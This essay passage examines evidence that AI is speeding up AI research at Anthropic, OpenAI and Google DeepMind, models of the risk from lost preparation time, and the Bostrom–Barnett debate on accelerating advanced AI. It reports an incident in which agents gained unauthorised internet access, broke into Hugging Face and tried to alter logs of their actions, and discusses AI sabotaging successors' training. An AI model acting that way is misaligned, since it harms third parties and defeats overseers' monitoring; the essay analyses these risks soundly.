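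### Other explanations for the faster pace

Progress in OpenAI's models accelerated similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and also linked it to reasoning models.

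*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic went through the same change as OpenAI a year later. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too, so each company sped up once. The best models are not improving at four times the original pace, as they would be if coding agents had added a second doubling to the first.

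This explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers. OpenAI's acceleration happened during METR's baseline period, so including its models raises the baseline pace and makes the later increase smaller.

METR would have to answer that a new training method can start an acceleration but not sustain it, because the easy gains run out. METR does separate the causes of the first increase from the causes of the current pace. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, at first without much help from agents. Most of the evidence that might decide between the two explanations is redacted.

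Part of the rise could also be a single jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger type of model than its Claude Opus series. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. Anthropic's own analysis placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 only about 1 point above it. If Mythos had already been speeding up research a great deal, one might expect Opus 4.7 to be further above the trend, though a new model takes time to affect the models that come after it.

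### Anthropic's own figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September 2026 the share was above 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Output per engineer has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and the figure in the filing for the third quarter was more than 45 times. Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently, but model capabilities did not start improving five times as fast between the two quarters, so the amount of code must be a poor guide to the pace of research.

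In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also tried to measure research more directly. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so they may share blind spots.

The company's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed it up by 4 times.

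Another test used 129 real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had done badly.

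### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Outsiders could not examine much of the evidence, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey.

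The next dispute was over an estimated speedup of about 2x. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2x plausible.

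In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for acceleration.

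### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

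Researchers at OpenAI are also using far more AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that the median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day at list prices in mid-August. The November figure was $2,400. In August, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

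Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress, and they are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

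AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between the two statements. Or AI may have kept progress steady while ideas became harder to find, which would be a large contribution even though progress didn't accelerate. The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on an index and a count of code changes. It also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without its progress clearly speeding up.

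### Why the measures disagree

Counting lines of code treats every line as equally valuable, and Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful but worth less than four years of an engineer's time, since Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on them.

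This difference between speed and value also appears in METR's survey of technical workers (2026). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a labour uplift of 4 would have to apply to all their work, including thinking and meetings. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely and offers a low-confidence guess that it was about 1.55.

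A randomised trial by METR shows that such self-assessments can be unreliable. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them faster. In the 2026 survey, a different group of workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about surveys.

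METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers most dependent on AI probably gained the most from it, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Finding people willing to work without AI for comparison gets harder as the tools become more useful.

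It is hard to estimate a speedup from success rates without also knowing how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing and checking take half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, the average task would take 2.8 hours, making researchers about 7% faster. At the October rate of 46%, it would take 2.1 hours, making them about 40% faster. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents harder ones.

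A capability index avoids these problems because it measures the resulting models. But it doesn't separate the causes of progress, and it becomes less accurate as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks. METR already describes Anthropic's benchmarks as increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

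Industry-wide figures can also be misleading because total growth can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration occurred partly because Anthropic, which had been growing 10-fold a year compared with OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, became a larger share of the total. Similarly, an index of the best available models can speed up when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, even if no developer has changed its pace.

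### How much comes from automated coding

No public measurement separates coding from the other ways AI helps research, and METR published no figures for individual stages of model development. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to make a rough estimate from the eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic produces. If today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, Kwa concludes, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

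Kwa's argument depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If coding took half of researchers' time and the mix of work were fixed, even instantaneous coding would only double their code output. An eightfold increase means either that coding used to take far more of their time or that each project now uses more code. In the second case, the extra code may be worth much less. One commenter on Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

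The table converts the increase in code into overall progress, using the assumptions of the earlier worked example, in which coding makes up 40% of research work. In the first row, the mix of work is fixed. In the other two rows, researchers can replace other work with code as easily as in a Cobb–Douglas function, and each new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

| Case | Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
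|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coding, fixed mix of work | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 8 times as much code, flexible mix | 2.30 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| 45 times as much code, flexible mix | 4.58 | 2.14 | 1.57 |

METR's figures imply that AI as a whole has multiplied Anthropic's pace of development by about 1.7. If the mix of work is fixed, faster coding explains at most a fifth of that increase. If the mix is flexible and all the code is as good as before, faster coding could explain almost four fifths. The second figure is probably much too high, given Anthropic's warning about counting lines of code.

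The rest would come from other kinds of help. At OpenAI, coding for research and infrastructure was the largest use of agents in January 2026, but by August researchers were also using them much more for technical support and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still accounted for very little of their use.

More training compute is a less likely explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, but more compute for experiments is harder to rule out. Researchers with more chips can test more ideas even if AI helps them no more than before, and OpenAI's experience shows that compute for experiments and help from AI often increase together.

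For someone deciding whether to work on coding agents, separating coding from other help may matter less than it seems, because the same agents do both. An agent that gets better at finding bugs will usually also get better at working out why a training run crashed. In the formula for added risk, *s* is the months of AI progress gained when better agents arrive a month sooner, which is roughly the overall pace minus 1. The table gives values of *s* from 0.15 to 0.57 for coding alone. Counting all the help AI gives at Anthropic, *s* is about 0.7. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, and AI is again responsible for 80% of the increase, *s* is about 0.3.

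## Why a faster pace could raise the risk of catastrophe

Faster AI progress is dangerous if people need time to prepare for very capable AI and the acceleration reduces that time. In the formula for added risk, the factor *r* is the probability of catastrophe added by each month of preparation lost, though it is easier to discuss per year. If AI reaches a dangerous level of capability in 2030 instead of 2031, researchers, companies and governments lose a year to prepare.

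Estimates of the risk depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Someone's estimate for extinction alone can be several times lower than their estimate for any of the three occurring.

Let *P*(*T*) be the probability of catastrophe if dangerous AI arrives after *T* more years of preparation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a simple model in which safety work removes the same fraction *g* of the remaining risk every year:

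*P*(*T*) = *p*₀ · (1 − *g*)^*T*

Here *p*₀ is the risk without any further preparation. Losing one year then adds:

*P*(*T* − 1) − *P*(*T*) = *P*(*T*) · *g* ÷ (1 − *g*)

Suppose the risk would be 20% after full preparation, and *g* is 10%. Losing a year of preparation raises the risk to 22.2%, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. If *g* is only 1%, the increase is 0.2 points. If *g* is 10% but the risk after full preparation would be only 1%, the increase is 0.1 points. Extra time therefore matters little to someone who thinks advanced AI is almost certainly safe, or to someone who expects disaster but thinks no amount of preparation would help.

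### What AI researchers fear

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

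Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers described it as a risk that makes all the others worse. In 17, they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and in six, they worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power.

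Researchers also doubted explosive growth on technical grounds in 16 of the interviews, though only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. At least 11 people must therefore have both doubted explosive growth and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff see new models improve firsthand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

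The sample is small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of them through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field devised the themes alone, nobody else checked them, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers behind some of the results. The study is good evidence that researchers who have thought about automated AI research often worry about it. It does not estimate how much risk a lost year adds, which depends on why preparation takes time.

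### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some research is easy to divide. For example, a hundred people can test a model's behaviour in a hundred situations at once. Other research has to happen in order because each step builds on the last, so hiring more people does not make it much faster. Theoretical work on how to reliably give an AI system a goal may be of this kind.

In one toy model, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, while the other 100 form four 25-year chains whose steps must be done in order. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves all four chains unfinished, even if it completes the other 900 person-years. On this view, it is a mistake to justify capabilities work on the grounds that it helps alignment research even more.

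In the toy model, the two lost years matter only if advanced AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was going to arrive sooner, the chains would have been unfinished anyway, and if later, there is still enough time to finish them. Since nobody knows the date or the length of the chains, a small acceleration slightly increases the chance that advanced AI arrives before they are finished.

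This mechanism requires alignment research to contain longer chains of sequential steps than capabilities research does. Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that all AI research has steps that extra researchers cannot shorten. Experiments include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results. These limits would slow capabilities research too, and Trammell thinks they could delay or even prevent runaway progress. If the two kinds of research are equally hard to divide, the mechanism is much weaker.

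According to Trammell, researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with a problem from alignment research would show whether alignment really is harder to divide.

### Laws, institutions and safety tests

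Many protections against dangerous AI depend on people and physical goods. For example, Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years to set up, so preparations that start only once a dangerous capability exists would come too late.

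This mechanism applies only where defence depends more on slow steps than attack does. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both, but organisations that take weeks to approve a software update would still be vulnerable. Slow steps can also delay the danger. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval.

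Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. They point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed, though a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. There is no agreed way to measure AI capabilities or people's capacity to control them, so knowing that AI is advancing faster than regulation does not establish how much danger this adds.

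Faster AI progress would also make it harder for safety testing to keep up. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month test would span five years of progress at the old rate. By the end, the company would have models much more capable than the one it had tested.

Shorter tests would provide less information. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. Five passes are only weak evidence that a system has the lower risk. Real tests may be more or less informative, but distinguishing between moderately risky systems is likely to take many of them.

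Tests before public release would also come too late if companies used their best models internally first. Governments and outside testers could hardly respond to a system they did not know about. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 researchers expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

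### Acceleration at a dangerous moment

In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that software progress could become ten times as fast once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He defined AGI as AI that can do all the cognitive work of researchers at an AI company. He argued that this acceleration would happen just as AI systems gained extremely dangerous capabilities and the methods that had kept earlier systems safe began to fail.

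Training algorithms had been getting more efficient by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In Davidson's example, they would improve at ten times that rate and become 10,000 times as efficient in a year, which he compared to going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4. The improvement would start from a system that could already match the researchers who built it.

The three developments could coincide because they have a common cause. A system that can do a researcher's job can also write sophisticated malware and produce work too complex for people to check. Many current safety methods rely on people checking that work. Competition would add to the danger. Companies can roughly track each other's computing power, but progress in software is much harder to see. A cautious company might therefore speed up merely because it suspected a rival had.

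This mechanism holds only if the acceleration is large and begins before people have found safety methods that work on more capable systems. The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than it was in 2023. Davidson proposed treating it as a warning sign if AI doubled the pace of software progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, so the company may already have passed that threshold. The comparison is rough because METR measured from a more recent starting point than Davidson proposed.

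The evidence on how well safety training generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the test was quite different from the training. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

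These findings concern new situations, whereas Davidson's argument is about much more capable systems. But more capable systems will also encounter situations their developers did not anticipate, especially if several years of progress happen in one year. The experiments suggest that some kinds of training will prepare systems for this much better than others, and companies need time to find out which.

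Others expect a less abrupt change. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that for years people have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. In his view, attempts to have AI improve AI have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. If the process stays gradual, companies will have more chances to notice when a safety method stops working. Davidson also thought a gradual acceleration was more likely than a sudden one, but a gradual start does not rule out a very fast pace later.

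### Losing track of how the systems work

When AI writes the code and runs the experiments, people see less of how a new system is built. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, might then sabotage the training of its successors without anyone noticing.

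According to Anthropic's figures, engineers now add 45 times as much code per day as they did in 2024. If they still had the same number of hours to review it, a change that used to get 45 minutes of human attention would now get one minute. In practice, AI systems also review code, so the danger depends on whether they catch the errors that people would have caught, including any that another AI system introduced deliberately.

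Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and they describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI that shows why it is difficult. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. This is strong evidence that agents can get around restrictions and interfere with monitoring. It is weaker evidence of a danger to future models, because the agents were not trying to change how OpenAI trained its models.

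People may also have less understanding to lose than the argument assumes. Even when engineers wrote all the training code, they could not tell from it how the finished model would behave. But they did know how the data, tests and safeguards worked, and they would need that knowledge to trace the cause of a failure.

Unlike the other three mechanisms, this one does not depend on speed. A company that delegated all its coding to AI without progressing any faster would still lose expertise. The product *c* × *s* × *r* omits this loss, so it understates the added risk if delegation itself is dangerous.

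### How much risk a lost year adds

Published estimates of how much risk a lost year adds are guesses, and they differ widely even between people who agree about the overall danger. In one online debate about pausing AI, one participant put the probability that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years at 6%, and the other put it at 4%. The first also put the probability of an AI takeover at 30%, and guessed that a well-timed two-year pause would reduce it by a third or a half, which is 10 to 15 percentage points, or 5 to 7.5 points per year. The second doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce the 4% risk of extinction.

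The higher estimate is for a pause that brings both more time and a larger share of effort for safety work. It assumes that without a pause, people would have only a few months between the full automation of AI research and having to hand safety work over to AI, with perhaps 7% of all effort going into safety. The pause would give them two years, roughly ten times as long, with about 70% of effort going into safety. A year in which companies carried on as usual would be worth far less.

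In another discussion, a participant considered the time between understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and building strongly superhuman AI. They guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. By that estimate, shortening the period from two years to one would lose 0.5% to 1% of that value, while shortening it from twenty years to nineteen would lose less than 0.1%.

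The value of a year also depends on how far AI has developed. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors and do not know its exact design. Once AGI exists, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, because researchers can examine it, test it and use it to help with safety research. He then expects fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that. These stages are assumptions, but they follow from the plausible ideas that the actual system is more informative than its predecessors and that researchers solve the easiest problems first.

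*r* may therefore be much lower for a single engineer's contribution today than for an industry-wide acceleration that continues past AGI. If one company's work makes better coding agents available slightly sooner, the whole schedule moves forward slightly, and people lose some preparation time before AGI. Automation as a whole also makes AI pass through the later, more valuable stage faster. METR's figures imply that AI has raised the pace of development at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it was. If the later stage would have lasted 12 months at the old pace, the same increase would shorten it to about 7.

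### Whether people would use the extra time well

Critics of a slowdown object that time by itself makes nothing safer. Companies might spend an extra year on capabilities, or on safety research that proves irrelevant to later systems. Much safety work also requires capable models to study, and researchers learn from what happens when people use those models. A pause would interrupt that process and could also create an overhang.

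The objection is strongest against slowing down early. Nobody can test how a system behaves before it exists, and Bostrom's stages imply that a year before AGI is less useful for safety work than a year just after it. In several of his scenarios, the best strategy is to speed up the early stage and then pause briefly once AGI exists.

The argument that researchers learn most from working with capable systems is much weaker as a case for going faster later on. If it is right, researchers need enough time with each system before the next replaces it. A rapid acceleration would disrupt this learning just as a pause would, because lessons from one generation might be out of date before anyone had applied them. During a slowdown, developers could also hold general capabilities steady while businesses kept adopting current models and researchers kept studying them.

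Researchers can also learn a lot from models they already have. Kutasov and colleagues studied older Claude models and discovered which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations, so they did not need the newest models. It is unclear how much useful work of this kind remains, and the value of extra time today depends partly on the answer.

Speeding up now to slow down later makes sense only if the later pause happens. According to Bostrom, it is unclear which AI company is ahead, and any lead amounts to a few months. A company acting alone could therefore pause only briefly before a competitor caught up. If nobody pauses, the early acceleration leaves less time to prepare and gives researchers no extra time with the systems they most need to study.

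## The case for reaching advanced AI sooner

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, reaching it sooner would also save people who would otherwise die waiting for it. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that might kill them immediately, when the disease will eventually kill them without it.

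### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder, makes this case most fully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He expects faster AI development to bring billions of living people better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He gives little weight to effects over millions or billions of years because he thinks nobody can predict them. He argues that people already reason this way about housing policy, surgery and war, and he sees no good reason to treat AI differently.

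Barnett also points out that the usual extinction scenarios assume extraordinarily capable AI. A system that could design molecular machines to kill everyone could also use that ability to cure ageing. For the same reason, he doubts developers could speed up medical AI while holding back everything else. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He thinks curing ageing will similarly require general-purpose agents that speed up the whole economy, and these are the systems that worry people in AI safety.

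His co-founders share his hopes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, add that full automation might eliminate chronic pain and let people improve their own minds. They also make the separate claim that full automation will come anyway.

Barnett would delay advanced AI by a year if that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would not delay it by ten years to cut the risk by one point. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, though at today's death rate the figure is about 620 million. He favours acceleration because he believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely change that risk.

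### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then save more living people than would die during the delay only if it cut the probability that everyone dies by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because advanced AI saves nobody if it kills everyone. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year, *P* the probability that everyone dies if AI arrives now, and Δ the reduction in that probability from waiting a year. A living person's chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI is 1 − *P* without the delay and (1 − *d*)(1 − *P* + Δ) with it. Waiting is better if:

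Δ > *d* · (1 − *P*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *P* is 20%, the threshold is 0.60 points. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier example, the last year of preparation cuts the risk by 2.2 points, so waiting is worthwhile. If it removes only 1% a year, that last year cuts the risk by 0.2 points, and living people would do better without the delay.

The same test applies to a single contribution to automated coding. In the formula *c* × *s* × *r*, the first two factors give the number of months by which the contribution brings advanced AI forward. Both the lives saved and the added risk scale with that number, so it affects the size of the net effect but not whether the effect is good or bad. The contribution harms living people on balance if *r*, the added risk per month, exceeds about 0.06 percentage points. The invented figure of 0.1 points used earlier would make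 it harmful, while 0.03 would make it beneficial.

The threshold changes a lot with what advanced AI achieves and who counts. The table assumes that *P* is small.

| What advanced AI achieves, and who counts | Risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prevents every death | 0.75 |
| Prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| Postpones every death by ten years | 0.15 |
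| Makes life twice as good but no longer | 1.3 |
| Prevents every death; future people count equally and outnumber the living 100 to 1 | 0.007 |

The third row uses Bostrom's estimate that the average living person has about 40 years left. If advanced AI would add ten years, that person would lose 50 years in a catastrophe. If AI is delayed by a year, the 0.75% of people who die during that year lose ten years each. That averages 0.075 years per living person, or 0.15% of the 50 years each would lose in a catastrophe.

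In the fourth row, everyone loses a year of much better life, so economic gains alone could justify more risk than preventing every death would. But doubling the quality of everyone's life is a very large gain. If life became only 10% better, the threshold would be about 0.23 points.

Bostrom and Barnett both recognise that the need for medical trials and factories may delay the benefits. If cures always come five years after advanced AI, delaying AI by a year still delays them by a year, and about as many people die from that delay as if cures came immediately. Fewer die from it only if something else, such as the time needed to build hospitals, determines when people get the cures.

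### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom calculates that launching advanced AI immediately would raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it carried a risk of death as high as 97%. He assumes that success would reduce everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of 40. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show whether a delay of a year or a decade would be worthwhile.

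His timing model addresses that question. Safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, as in the formula given earlier, and the best delay in years is:

*t** = (1 ÷ *k*) · ln[*p*₀ · (*m*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *k* is −ln(1 − *g*), *p*₀ is the risk of launching immediately, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If *p*₀ is 20% and *g* is 10%, the best delay is about eight months.

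But Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5%, so that the average person has 40 years left. The current death rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are not yet old. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With *m*₀ at 0.75%, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows how strongly the result depends on a simplifying assumption.

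Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers. In his model, caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, while expecting a much better life after AI arrives favours a shorter one. People's interests also differ, because someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one.

### Future generations and consent

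Counting future people makes delay much easier to justify, as the last row of the table shows, even at a modest ratio of 100 to 1. Bostrom argued in an earlier essay that the future could contain more than 10²³ lives if humanity spread through space. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would then outweigh billions of lives saved by faster progress.

Barnett replies that this argument fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive and build a civilisation of their own. He considers that a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not the loss of the whole future. He also thinks the effects of a delay would fade over time unless the delay permanently changed the kind of future AI creates.

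Barnett's reply depends on AI successors having lives as valuable as those of the people they replace. He thinks they could, because he sees no reason why only biological minds should matter morally. Someone who disagrees, or who cares about human descendants in particular, still has to count the human generations that extinction would prevent. For them, extinction is also an exception to the rule that distant effects are unpredictable, because it is permanent.

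Long delays are still hard to justify if other dangers continue in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. In such models, superintelligence carries a one-off risk but protects people from other catastrophes, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves quickly enough to outweigh those dangers.

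The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis ignores consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom has since said that he would not defend his focus on existing people as the correct view all things considered.

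Few people have tried to estimate how much extinction risk the public would accept to get advanced AI sooner. In one online discussion, participants' estimates of the risk people would commonly accept to get it a year sooner ranged from about 0.01% to nearly 1%. People may care more about their children growing up than about ending deaths from old age, which would put the acceptable risk well below 0.75%. The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people and very long lives for the rest. Many people who might take the first gamble would refuse to impose the second outcome.

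The weakest part of Barnett's case is his claim that delay barely reduces risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. But those technologies failed in one place at a time, and people survived to learn from each failure. In January 2026 he also wrote that current models behave ethically in the vast majority of interactions and that he saw no evidence that this was a deception. OpenAI's agents later broke into another company and tried to alter the records of their actions. That incident makes models' usual good behaviour weaker evidence that more capable agents will be safe, though it does not show that the good behaviour is a pretence.

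### Overhangs

Another argument for speed is that slowing down now could make progress more abrupt later. If companies stop training larger models for two years but researchers keep tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, the same chips will provide nine times as much effective compute when training resumes. A single training run could then produce a jump that would otherwise have come in several smaller steps, and people would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

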